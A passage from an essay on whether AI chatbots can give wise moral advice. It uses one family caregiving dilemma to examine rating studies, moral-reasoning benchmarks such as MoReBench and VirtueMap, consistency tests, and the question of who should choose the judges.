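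If the message had included his remark about being enough trouble and the model had overlooked it, the model would have read the message badly, and a better model might not make the same mistake. If the daughter left the remark out, or he never made it, even the best model would have to ask, because the message would contain no remark to notice.

A good adviser would choose questions whose answers could change the recommendation:

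- What had she offered when he said no? If she had just offered to give up her job, he may have been refusing that and nothing else.
- Does he accept help from anyone else, such as a neighbour who does his shopping?
- Does he know that she is thinking of resigning?
- Would he have someone in if it cost her nothing? She may need to put this one to him.

Suppose the answers show that he has been trying to protect her. Resigning would then bring about what he feared, and leaving him alone would deny him help that he wants. She might do better to keep her job and arrange a carer for two mornings a week, telling him truthfully that she would worry less at work. If instead he wants his house to himself, then even with the same falls, distance and pension, the carer would be an intrusion, and he might accept no more than an alarm round his neck.

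Some evidence suggests that models can identify missing information. Four of the six models that Kilov and colleagues tested did this better than ordinary people on the ready-made scenarios, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so on the new ones. But the researchers had told everyone to look for gaps. In an ordinary conversation nobody gives that instruction, and the chatbot has to judge whether to answer straight away or ask first. It could also give a conditional answer, with one plan if the father means his refusal and another if he doesn't. This is better than a guess, provided the daughter then finds out whether he means it.

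A personalised adviser such as iSAGE, which Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, would start with more information. It would be trained on the daughter's past writing, so it might take into account, without her having to say so, that she always agrees to too much and regrets it. It would be less help with her father, because it would have only what had reached her messages and records, and he has been careful to keep his fear out of them.

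Philosophers also disagree about whether advice should be personal in this way. Leuenberger's *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors* (2025) argues that the personal nature of deliberation, which Queloz had stressed, favours general advisers. In his reply, *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025), Queloz argues that both general and personalised advisers have fundamental limits. His earlier article gives one reason to be wary of personalised advisers. If people sometimes find out what matters most to them only by deliberating, a model fitted to the daughter's past judgements would base its advice on what she thought before her father fell, and could miss what she would discover by deliberating now.

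Her aunt can phone him, which is a different advantage. He may tell her he is fine, as he tells everybody, but she will hear how long he takes to say it.

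## What it shows that people rate AI advice highly

Several groups of researchers have shown people answers to moral questions from a chatbot and from a human without saying which was which, and people have usually rated the chatbot's answers at least as highly. People can approve of bad advice, so high ratings alone don't show that chatbots can advise wisely. How strong the evidence is depends on what the raters compared and how well they could judge it.

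### The comparative moral Turing test

Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by having a judge question it and a person and try to tell which is which. In 2000, Colin Allen and colleagues suggested a version in which the questions are about morality. They noticed that a machine could fail this moral Turing test by giving better answers than the person, because the judge could then identify it by the quality of its answers. They therefore proposed a comparative version, in which the judge says which answers are more moral. The machine passes if its answers are judged at least as moral as the person's.

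Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried a simplified form of this on GPT-4. They asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong. Five of the acts broke a moral rule, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and five broke only a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. For each act, 286 American adults then compared the best student answer with GPT-4's first answer on ten questions, such as which writer was more virtuous. The researchers didn't tell these raters that a computer was involved.

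The table gives GPT-4's average lead, which is the number of pairs in which a rater favoured GPT-4 minus the number in which she favoured the student. The lead can range from −10 to 10.

| Quality | GPT-4's average lead |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | 3.0 |
| More rational | 2.4 |
| Rater agrees with it more | 2.1 |
| More trustworthy | 1.5 |
| More virtuous | 1.2 |
| Fairer | 1.1 |
| A better person | 1.1 |
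| More compassionate | 0.1 (not significant) |

Aharoni and colleagues call the overall effect large because most raters favoured GPT-4, though not by much. A rater who thought GPT-4 more virtuous in five pairs and the student more virtuous in four, with no preference in the last, would have given GPT-4 a lead of 1. GPT-4 did best on intelligence and rationality, which Aristotle would have said a clever swindler can also have.

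The researchers then told the raters that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. Four-fifths of the raters were right more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one. Allen and colleagues had thought a good enough machine might do this.

However, the questions were easy. Hardly anyone needs practical wisdom to see that armed robbery is wrong. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man to feed his addiction, and GPT-4 wrote that he had violated the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy. Raters were comparing two short justifications of a verdict they already accepted, whereas the daughter needs help reaching one.

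### Comparisons with a newspaper's ethicist

Dillion and colleagues (2025) later used harder questions and a stronger opponent. They had 900 people rate advice from GPT-4o and Kwame Anthony Appiah on 50 dilemmas. Appiah is a philosopher at New York University who answers readers' dilemmas in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, people rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes GPT-4o's advantage as slight.

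Nuance is probably the closest of these qualities to what the daughter needs, and GPT-4o did well to match a professional philosopher on it. But GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which may explain part of its advantage on the other qualities. Some of the columns may also have been in its training data.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, dealt with the second problem by choosing 20 dilemmas that the newspaper had published after GPT-4's release. The three researchers, from the Wharton business school, also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example of style. Scientific American notes that GPT-4 had already been trained on many of his earlier columns. The AI advice in this study was therefore partly modelled on the columnist whose advice it was compared with, and GPT-4 might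 have answered the same letters differently without the example.

For a 2023 pilot study, the researchers recruited online participants, business students and a panel of academics and clergy. Some participants rated single replies for usefulness on a scale from 1 to 7, and they gave the two sources about equal ratings. Others saw both replies and chose the more useful one. The main study divided 642 online participants into three groups. One group read only the dilemmas and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. The other two groups read both replies, but only one was told the source of each.

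| Participants | What they saw | Choices in favour of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot: online participants | Both replies, source hidden | 59.6% |
| Pilot: academics and clergy | Both replies, source hidden | 55.5% |
| Pilot: business students | Both replies, source hidden | 51.3% |
| Main study, first group | The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Main study, second group | Both replies, source shown | 46.8% |
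| Main study, third group | Both replies, source hidden | 53.7% |

People favoured the human 72.6% of the time in the abstract, but only 46.3% of the time when they read the advice blind. Part of that gap may come from the wording of the questions. Meincke and colleagues point out that they asked the first group whose advice they would prefer to receive, and the other two groups which reply was more useful. Someone could find the chatbot's reply more useful and still want to hear from a person, so the gap may not mean that reading the advice removed a prejudice. The second and third groups answered the same question about the same replies, so the difference between them, about seven percentage points, is a better measure of the label's effect.

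On four of the 20 dilemmas, people who had read both replies with their sources chose the AI less often than people who had read neither. These dilemmas were less emotional than the rest. One was about moving unattended beach gear. Appiah had said clearly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. Van Nuenen found that models were similarly reluctant to say what to do when he compared them with commenters on a relationship forum. Here, that reluctance seems to have lost GPT-4 some approval.

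Developers have since replaced all these models. A more recent paper, *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), examines an important skill for giving advice, finding a way out when both of the obvious options are bad. For the daughter, two weeks' leave would be such a way out. The researchers compared suggestions from people and from three models on 100 cases. Equally good sources would each have won about half of their comparisons. The human suggestions won 29% when the task was to find a compromise and 24% when it was to reframe the problem. They came closest to half on the feasibility of reframed alternatives, where they won 43%. The models' advantage is much larger than GPT-4's was over Appiah, though the human opponents were also different.

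### Style and the name on the advice

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to Aharoni and colleagues in the same journal, attributes GPT-4's success to the way it writes. Some details of the original study fit this explanation. GPT-4's answers were on average a quarter longer than the students', even after the researchers asked it to be brief. When raters later said how the two sources differed, 70% mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length. Aharoni and colleagues grant that style may have mattered, but add that style is hard to separate from content, because readers use a writer's word choice to work out what he means.

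The Wharton result makes it harder to attribute the high ratings entirely to style. GPT-4 was imitating Appiah's manner, and raters who didn't know the source still found its advice about as useful as his. But imitating a good writer is also a way of benefiting from style, and Meincke and colleagues accept that their participants judged the substance and the writing together. One way to separate the two would be to have a model rewrite the human answers, or have people rewrite the model's, as Kilov and colleagues suggest for their own comparisons of models and people.

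Style can also affect ratings indirectly, by suggesting who wrote an answer. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) asked 153 people to read answers to dilemmas, guess whether a person or a model had written each one, and say whether they agreed with it. Length, typing errors and words such as "I" affected the guesses but had no direct association with agreement. People agreed less with answers that they took to be a machine's, whoever had written them. On the most troubling dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, they agreed more with the models than with the humans, but tended to assume that the answers they liked were human. The models were early ones from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, so the result is better evidence about the raters than about current chatbots.

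The clearest evidence about the label comes from *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025), which kept the advice identical. In the first of its four studies, 1,008 people in the United Kingdom read dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Each participant said what should be done, then read a recommendation attributed to either a human expert or an AI. People trusted the AI less, were less willing to rely on it for other issues, and would have blamed someone more for following its advice.

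This distrust may be reasonable. Even participants who agreed with the AI's recommendation expected to disagree with it more often in future than they would with a human, as if it had been right by luck. One sound recommendation is weak evidence of an adviser's general tendency, and people have more experience judging other people than judging machines. A blind test deliberately hides who gave the advice. This makes it a fair way to compare two recommendations, but the daughter would reasonably want to know who the adviser was before asking for a third.

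### Whether approval is evidence of wisdom

Myers and Everett also found that people trusted an adviser much more when it recommended what they already thought was right. This agreement predicted trust more strongly than whether the adviser was a human or a machine. Similarly, Aharoni's raters agreed more with the answers of the writer they found more trustworthy and intelligent. If approval depends heavily on agreement, an adviser could gain approval by repeating common opinion.

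Suppose two advisers answer ten letters. One always recommends what most people think. The other is wise, and recommends the same thing on eight letters but correctly recommends something else on the other two. On every letter, 70% of raters hold the majority view. Raters choose the advice they agree with, and choose at random when both advisers recommend the same thing. The first adviser wins 50% of the choices on eight letters and 70% on two, which is 54% overall. GPT-4 won almost exactly that share in the main Wharton study when the source was hidden.

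The match is a coincidence and doesn't show that GPT-4 was repeating common opinion. A model that gave better advice than Appiah could have got the same score if the raters only sometimes noticed. Both explanations fit the score, so we can't use it to choose between them. The raters' verdicts are also least reliable on the two letters where the advisers differ, which is where wisdom would show.

Preference training makes the problem worse, because in a blind test a new group of people does almost what the raters did in training. If the training worked, we should expect a high score whether the original raters rewarded good judgement or a reassuring tone.

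In the raters' defence, people can often recognise a good point that they would never have thought of. Aristotle said that the guest judges the dinner better than the cook. Someone who reads the daughter's letter might think only of her father and her pension, then see that a reply is better because it asks what her brother will do. That rater would be approving advice that improved on her own opinion. Researchers could test how often this happens by recording what raters think before they read any advice, as Myers and Everett did, and then counting how often raters prefer advice that goes against their initial view.

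There is some evidence that raters share a loose standard. In both experiments by Kilov and colleagues, on average nearly three-quarters of raters agreed on which of two answers was better. That is more agreement than chance would produce, but if eight people chose by tossing coins, the larger side would still contain about 64% of them on average. These raters ranked the philosophers no higher than ordinary people, so expertise in ethics may not help someone meet the raters' standard.

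Another experiment raises doubts about how closely people examine the reasons they are given. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), a chatbot gave recommendations on everyday dilemmas with good reasons, absurd reasons or none. People were no more persuaded by recommendations with good reasons than by those with none, although absurd reasons may have put them off. The researchers suspect that people follow a rule of thumb, accepting advice that seems good enough. If raters do the same, they will mark down plainly foolish advice but fail to distinguish adequate advice from wise advice.

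### Whether experts are better judges

The Wharton panel of four pastors, a rabbi and 13 academics was meant to address this worry, because people who think about ethics for a living should be better at noticing a neglected obligation or an argument that doesn't follow. The panel gave the advice an average usefulness rating just below 5 out of 7, and chose GPT-4's reply over Appiah's slightly more often than not.

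But the panel was very small. Seventeen of the 18 experts responded, and the researchers had assigned only 11 to choose between the two replies. Their choices are compatible with a true preference for GPT-4 anywhere from about 34% to 75%, so either Appiah or the model could be the clear favourite. The experts and the business students both favoured GPT-4 less than the online participants did. We would expect this if training helped people notice weaknesses that others miss, but with groups this small the difference may be due to chance.

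A larger panel would measure more precisely what experts approve of. But an adviser that repeated opinions common among academics and clergy could please them as easily as one that repeated popular opinions could please the public. The experts' approval is better evidence than the public's only if they are better judges of practical matters, and a degree in philosophy or theology doesn't guarantee that. Aristotle would have asked whether they had experience of life. They also had only the letter and the replies to judge from.

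Experts' ratings can be more informative when researchers ask a narrower question than which reply is more useful. In the 2026 study of moral alternatives, two expert evaluators marked each item on a checklist "yes", "a bit" or "no". A checklist makes omissions in fluent writing easier to notice, if it includes the right items. Other researchers score a model's reasoning directly, and *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* examines whether 13 models reason morally or only sound as if they do.

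### What ratings can establish

Readers' opinions are the best evidence of some qualities, such as clarity. If most readers find a reply clear, it is clear to readers like them. A daughter who has slept badly for a month may get more from a plain reply of average wisdom than from a profound one she can't follow. Readers are also fairly good judges of whether a reply has taken the asker's worries seriously, though flattery can give the same impression.

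Ratings also suggest that readers often can't detect any lack of feeling or experience in a few paragraphs written by a chatbot. Aharoni's raters found GPT-4's answers no less compassionate than the students', and the Wharton experts did not find its advice clearly less useful than a distinguished philosopher's. Sparrow could accept these findings, since he thinks the weight of advice depends partly on who gives it. He might even see them as a reason to disclose the source.

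Ratings are much weaker evidence that the advice was right. The participants judged it within minutes, for a stranger, and didn't have to live with the result. If the daughter rated the chatbot's reply tonight and again in a year, she might give it two very different scores, and the second would draw on what had happened to her father. Her father might rate it differently from either. In the main Wharton study, the researchers asked participants to imagine being the person who had written in, which in this case would be the daughter, not her father.

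## Whether tests of moral reasoning can tell wisdom from imitation

Someone who rates a single reply can't tell what the chatbot would have said if the facts had been different, but researchers can find out by changing the facts and asking again. In February 2026 the philosopher Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published a plan in *Nature* for systematic tests of this kind.

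Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance (giving answers that people judge morally acceptable) from moral competence (giving such answers for the reasons that make them right). OKDIARIO's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta* compares performance without competence to copying a neighbour's answers in an exam. A competent adviser might recommend that the daughter take two weeks' leave because she can go back to work afterwards and hasn't yet asked her father what he wants. If she had already spent a month with him, the adviser would recommend something else.

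Competence in this sense doesn't require a will or feelings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a stronger sense in which current models have no moral competence, because it requires a capacity for motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Most philosophers who deny that a chatbot can be virtuous mean something like this, and test results are unlikely to change their minds.

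### Testing for the right reasons

A model trained on published dilemmas and philosophers' comments on them may reproduce a sound answer without working it out. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. They suggest adversarial tests, which use unusual cases that resemble familiar ones. In their example, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The arrangement sounds like incest because the child would be the son's genetic half-sibling, but the moral considerations are different. A model that condemned it as incest would probably be responding to the surface resemblance.

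Researchers could write a similar test for the daughter's case. Her message would describe her father as before, but add that he fell both times at the ice rink, where he is learning to skate. A reply recommending an alarm and a weekday carer would suggest that the model was repeating standard advice. A sensible reply would be weaker evidence of competence, because the model might have read about elderly skaters.

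Most decisions also involve several considerations, which a competent adviser has to separate from details that don't matter. UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, gives the example of deceiving one's spouse, which is usually wrong but acceptable when planning a surprise party. The day of the week, by contrast, makes no difference. Haas and colleagues therefore propose changing one detail at a time, such as a person's age or the cost of a mistake, and checking whether the answer changes when it should. Unlike adversarial cases, which mainly expose a lack of competence, such tests can provide evidence of it.

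A simple score would be the share of relevant changes that alter a model's advice minus the share of irrelevant ones that do. A model that changed its advice after 8 of 10 relevant changes and 3 of 10 irrelevant ones would score 0.5. A model that always changed its advice, or never did, would score 0.

Somebody has to decide which changes are relevant before calculating this score. Whether the father also has a son would matter a lot to people who think care is a daughter's duty, and much less to others. According to UAB Reporter, no clever test can solve this problem, and Haas and colleagues think it may take an international effort to write tests for particular cultures. Haas and colleagues also cite research in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

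The philosopher Joshua May, one of the plan's co-authors, doesn't believe that current systems are morally competent. He objects that researchers who speak of "moral expertise" assume the models have a capacity that nobody can yet test for. But without such tests, nobody can show that the models lack it either.

### Agreement with a reference answer

Most existing tests are much simpler. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed in *Beyond Verdicts*, 68 tested models on their verdicts, and 52 compared models' judgements with a reference answer, such as the judgements of crowdworkers or experts.

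Suppose a test of moral reasoning has 100 yes-or-no questions and is scored against the majority's answers, ten of which are wrong. A model that repeats majority opinion scores 100. A wise model that answers every question correctly scores 90, but so does a careless one that disagrees with the majority only on ten questions where the majority is right. The test therefore ranks the imitator above the wise model and can't distinguish the wise model from the careless one. Using experts' answers instead would help only if the experts were wiser than the majority, and a model wiser than the experts would still lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

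Snoswell and colleagues also warn that majority answers may contradict one another. Suppose three judges agree that the daughter should resign if her father needs daily help and only she can give it, but not otherwise:

| | Does he need daily help? | Is she the only one who can give it? | Should she resign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
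| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority is inconsistent even though each judge is consistent. If a model matched the majority perfectly, its answers to the daughter would be that her father needs daily help only she can give, and that she should stay at work.

Snoswell and colleagues would rather test whether a model meets the standards we expect of one another in a society where reasonable people disagree. They want its verdicts to fall within an acceptable range, its reasons to be adequate, its answers to be consistent across similar cases, and its mistakes to be reasonable. A model could then disagree with most people without losing marks. But somebody has to decide which verdicts are acceptable, and many of an abolitionist's neighbours would have rejected his verdict on slavery.

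Snoswell and colleagues also found that 33 of the papers asked models for reasons and 27 evaluated the quality of the reasoning, but none checked whether a model's stated reasons had led to its verdict. One way to check is to remove a reason. If the chatbot tells the daughter to keep her job because of the pension, researchers could change the message so that the pension is nearly worthless. If the chatbot then gives the same advice for a new reason, the pension probably didn't determine its original advice.

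### Scoring the steps of an argument

In *MoReBench* (2025), Chiu and colleagues tried to score models' reasoning instead of their verdicts. They collected 1,000 scenarios, roughly three-fifths of them about advising a person and the rest about an AI acting on its own. In one, a friend has cooked an unappetising meal to show affection, and the user wonders whether to eat it anyway. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, most of them with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about the scenarios, and a second expert reviewed each set.

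Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something critically harmful to the response, to +3, for something essential. In the daughter's case, an expert might give +3 to considering whether her father understands the risk of another fall, +1 to mentioning her brother, and −3 to advising her to deceive her father. A response scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 if it meets every negative criterion and no positive one. The researchers used a language model to decide which criteria a response met.

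The main results are for the thinking traces, the notes a model writes before its reply, of 14 models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For some commercial models, the researchers could see only summaries of the traces. The table gives the percentage of criteria the traces satisfied.

| Part of the reasoning | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
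| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7 | 32.1 | 69.1 |
| Setting out the reasoning clearly | 53.6 | 32.1 | 71.0 |
| Weighing considerations against one another | 47.9 | 26.9 | 65.1 |
| Helping the person to decide | 50.1 | 27.0 | 71.1 |
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1 | 72.0 | 85.5 |

The models did much better at avoiding harm than at anything else. They did worst, though only by a few points, at weighing considerations, which is closest to what Aquinas meant by judgement. Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied 32.3% of the criteria for helping the person to decide. Chiu and colleagues found that Claude models often proposed a nuanced compromise without saying what to do next.

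Unlike a test of verdicts, this method can give a good score to an unpopular conclusion. The researchers had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the two sets of arguments scored almost the same on average, 53 and 55. A score near 50 may not mean that the reasoning is bad, since the experts' own best efforts scored little more. However, a model gets no credit for an important consideration that the experts overlooked, so unusual insight would not raise an adviser's score.

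Chiu and colleagues also compared the scores with results on tests of general reasoning, mathematics and programming, and with a measure of users' preferences. The correlations ran from −0.245 to 0.216, and the researchers conclude that these other measures can't predict moral reasoning. But with only 14 models, a measured correlation of 0.216 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.36 to 0.67. The largest model in a family was usually not the best, possibly because smaller models write out more of their reasoning and so meet more criteria. When the researchers adjusted the scores for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families they compared.

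In a separate set of 150 scenarios, the researchers told the models to reason according to a particular moral theory. The models averaged 65.9 with Kant's ethics of duty and 64.8 with Bentham's utilitarianism, but only 58.0 with Aristotle's virtue ethics. The researchers suggest that duty and utility may be more common in academic writing. Aristotle's theory may also be harder to imitate because it offers less of a procedure to follow.

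### Whether the low scores were the models' fault

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the models' low scores partly reflect the task. The experts listed everything a good analysis should contain, whereas the models answered an open question, and a good answer leaves things out. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave models the experts' task of writing criteria, and measured how much of the experts' lists the models covered in 100 cases.

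| Model | Score for an open answer | Coverage when writing criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

This is good evidence that the models have learned more than they put into a single answer. But LLaMA 3.2 3B is a very small model, and its lists covered almost as much as Gemini's. Either small models have also learned most of what the experts think relevant, as Zhu and Lazar believe, or writing lists is a poor way to tell good judges from bad ones. A checklist about honesty, consequences and people's wishes would probably cover a good deal of almost any dilemma, but the daughter needs to know which considerations should decide her case.

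Zhu and Lazar also found that considerations appearing only in the models' lists outnumbered those appearing only in the experts' lists by more than two to one. They used GPT-5.4 to help identify these considerations, and its own lists did best by this measure, which is a reason for some caution. They also argue that 44% of the experts' criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own standard. Rewriting these criteria raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average, so the scores depend heavily on how the experts worded their criteria.

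Both teams used language models as judges. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* describes this as a bootstrapping problem, because we can't assume the judge can recognise a good moral point if we don't yet know whether models can. Chiu and colleagues did compare their judge's decisions with those of human experts, and the judge scored about 76 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. This shows that it could usually tell whether a response met a criterion, but not that it could recognise a good point that no criterion mentioned.

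### A questionnaire for Aristotle's virtues

*Position* (2026) argues that researchers have focused on whether models share human moral priorities and neglected whether they can work out what those priorities require in practice. A model might value honesty and still not know what honesty requires when a colleague makes a mistake in a spreadsheet.

VirtueMap is a questionnaire of seven ethical dilemmas that Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos (2026) gave to nine families of models in *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas*. In one dilemma, managers have already praised a report that contains a mistake, and a colleague asks the user not to mention the mistake. The five possible responses range from reporting the mistake at once to leaving the report unchanged. Each model ranks the responses from most to least ethically preferable, without explaining its ranking.

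The researchers then compare this ranking with five others, which order the same responses by how well they express practical wisdom, justice, truthfulness, courage and temperance. They wrote these orderings themselves and kept each one only if more than 100 people had assessed it and at least 95% of them had confirmed it. The top response in a ranking gets 5 points, the next 4, and so on down to 1. For each response, the researchers multiply its points in the model's ranking by its points in the virtue ordering, and add up the products to get a total *A*. Identical rankings give 55 and opposite ones give 35, so the final score is

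*S* = 100 × (*A* − 35) / 20.

A random ranking would score 50 on average. Swapping two neighbouring responses in a perfect ranking costs five points, so a score of 90 is about two such swaps away from the key. Across 44 complete runs of the questionnaire, the results were:

| Virtue | Average | Lowest family | Highest family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical wisdom | 90.4 | Llama, 87.4 | Qwen, 93.4 |
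| Truthfulness | 82.3 | DeepSeek, 78.8 | Claude, 86.0 |
| Justice | 80.5 | DeepSeek, 74.1 | MiniMax, 83.8 |
| Courage | 78.0 | DeepSeek, 72.1 | Claude, 83.1 |
| Temperance | 76.9 | MiniMax, 72.0 | GPT, 82.3 |

The high score for practical wisdom may not measure what Aristotle meant, because the key consists of orderings that nearly everyone confirmed. A model that followed common opinion about what is wise would do very well, and a wise model that saw a good reason to depart from that opinion would lose points. Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos also acknowledge that showing respondents the proposed ordering before they judged it may have biased the respondents towards confirming it.

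The researchers think the models may have done well on practical wisdom because they often prefer balanced responses. If so, a model could earn a high score by habitually compromising, which isn't what Aristotle meant by a mean. For example, if the spreadsheet contained the dose of a drug that patients would receive that afternoon, the only sensible response would be to report the mistake at once.

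Aristotle would also have found the separate scores strange, since in his view a model that was really deficient in temperance would be deficient in wisdom too.

A fixed questionnaire can measure how a model ranks responses and whether its rankings change when researchers repeat the test, but it can't show that the model has the firm character Aristotle required for virtue. We wouldn't accept a questionnaire as proof of a person's virtue either. The daughter's brother could rank truthfulness first in his answers and still mislead her about the cost of carers. Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos say that their results describe patterns of response and don't show that models literally have virtues.

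### Consistency and its limits

VirtueMap's models were fairly consistent. When they ranked the same responses again, they put about nine out of ten pairs in the same order. The researchers shuffled the options each time but left the wording of the dilemmas unchanged.

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked three related questions about each scenario, varying the wording, and told the model to follow one school of ethics throughout, either deontology (the ethics of duty), utilitarianism or virtue ethics. They then used AI systems and human annotators to translate the answers into logical statements and look for contradictions. In these statements, O(*t*) means that *t* is obligatory and P(*t*) that it is permitted. If *t* is telling her father the truth, "she must tell him the truth" is O(*t*) and "she may mislead him to get a carer in" is P(not *t*).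 These contradict each other, because an act can't be obligatory if it is permissible not to do it.

The share of answers that contradicted each other ranged from almost none to 78%, depending on the school of ethics and the scenario. All three models were fairly small ones that anyone can download, so the figures may not hold for leading commercial systems. Each model gave only three answers per scenario, which makes three pairs to compare, so the highest figures may rest on very few cases. Some changes in the answers may also have been reasonable, because the questions introduced slightly different moral tensions.

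Self-contradiction is bad in an adviser whatever the majority thinks, so consistency can be tested without a reference answer. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) similarly proposes measuring competence by structural conditions instead of comparing models with people. But consistency isn't enough for wisdom, since a chatbot that told every daughter to resign would be consistent. And a wise adviser may look inconsistent to someone who has missed the relevant difference between two cases. Aquinas would return a deposit to its owner, but not if the owner were an enemy of his country, and a researcher who thought the two cases were alike would count this as a contradiction.

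### Knowing the limits of one's knowledge

Psychologists offer a different account of what to test. In *Imagining and Building Wise Machines* (2024), Samuel Johnson, Igor Grossmann and colleagues describe wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analysis alone can't solve. Some, such as rules of thumb, deal with the problem itself. Others are metacognitive, which means that people use them to manage their own thinking, for example by recognising the limits of their knowledge, considering other people's perspectives and adapting to the context. Johnson and colleagues argue that AI systems are particularly weak at metacognition.

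This account fits the daughter's case well because much depends on what her father hasn't said. But someone could also use the strategies for bad ends. If her brother used them to talk her into resigning, he would be clever rather than wise.

The account does suggest a test that needs no agreement about ethics, because researchers can check some of an adviser's uncertainty against facts. Suppose again that 1,000 daughters send the same message, and that 700 of the fathers want to be left alone while 300 are afraid of being a burden. Researchers could ask a model how probable it is that a given father wants to be left alone, find out the truth, and average the squared errors. This measure, which statisticians call the Brier score, is lower for better predictions:

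| What the model does | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Says it is certain that he wants to be left alone | 0.30 |
| Says the chance is 50% | 0.25 |
| Says the chance is 70% | 0.21 |
| Asks a question that settles the matter, then answers | 0 |

A chatbot that adds "I may be wrong" to every reply gets no credit on this test, and one that always answers 50% does worse than one whose estimates reflect how common each kind of father is. A chatbot that asks for more information when it needs it does best. Only three of the papers surveyed by Snoswell and colleagues tested whether models can identify when they need more information. The clearest example was ClarifyDelphi, from 2023.

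Researchers could similarly test whether a model can consider other perspectives by having it predict what the father would say about a plan and then asking him. The accuracy of the prediction doesn't depend on what most people think. But the test can't determine how much his wishes should count against his safety, and no later fact will settle that part of the daughter's question.

### A test that could separate them

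To distinguish wisdom from imitation of the majority, researchers need cases in which informed judgement and majority opinion differ. Slavery is the usual example of majority error, but it would be useless here because a model could condemn it by imitating either the abolitionist writing in its training data or the views of almost everyone alive today.

Researchers could find better cases by surveying the public about many practical problems. A random sample of the same public would then spend several days on each problem, hearing from people with relevant experience and from those whom the decision affects. The useful cases would be those where the sample ended up with a different view from the public's. They would also have to be unpublished, like the stories Kilov and colleagues used, so that no model could have learned the answers in training.

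A test made up only of such cases would have an obvious flaw, because a model could pass it by always contradicting the majority. It also needs cases in which the informed view and the majority's view agree. With 20 yes-or-no cases of each sort, the expected results are:

| Adviser | Matches when the two views agree | Matches when they differ | Total out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the majority | 20 | 0 | 20 |
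| Always contradicts the majority | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Tosses a coin | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Always reaches the informed view | 20 | 20 | 40 |

A high total score would show that a model wasn't just following the majority, but not that it had good reasons or that the informed view was right. People who study a problem for several days can still share a prejudice or defer to whoever speaks best.

The researchers should therefore also have the reasons scored, by judges who disagree about the cases. They could then keep every judge's score, as Russo and colleagues kept every verdict, instead of averaging the scores. Suppose three judges think the daughter should resign, three think she should stay, and two chatbots both tell her to stay. The three judges who agree with that advice approve of both chatbots' reasons. Of the three who disagree, none approves of the first chatbot's reasons, but two call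 the second's reasons good ones that they would weigh differently. An average across all six judges would give the chatbots 50% and 83%. The less favourable side alone gives them 0% and 67%, which makes it clearer that the first chatbot persuaded only the judges who already agreed with it.

This method could reward a chatbot for advice so vague that nobody objects, so the judges should first check that the reply recommends something. It could also fail a chatbot whose advice was wiser than any of the six judges' own views, because no panel can reliably recognise an insight that every member rejects. Mill's remark about beliefs that seem obvious to a whole age applies to judges too.

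At present, whoever builds a test chooses the judges. Chiu and colleagues chose people trained in moral philosophy, more than half of them from the United States, while Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos relied on people who answered an online questionnaire. Google DeepMind staff helped write the plan in *Nature*, and an OpenAI grant helped fund the survey by Snoswell and colleagues. These ties don't show that the plan or the survey is biased, but a company shouldn't choose the people who decide whether its own product gives wise advice. An independent body in each country could choose them instead, if it published whom it had chosen and why.

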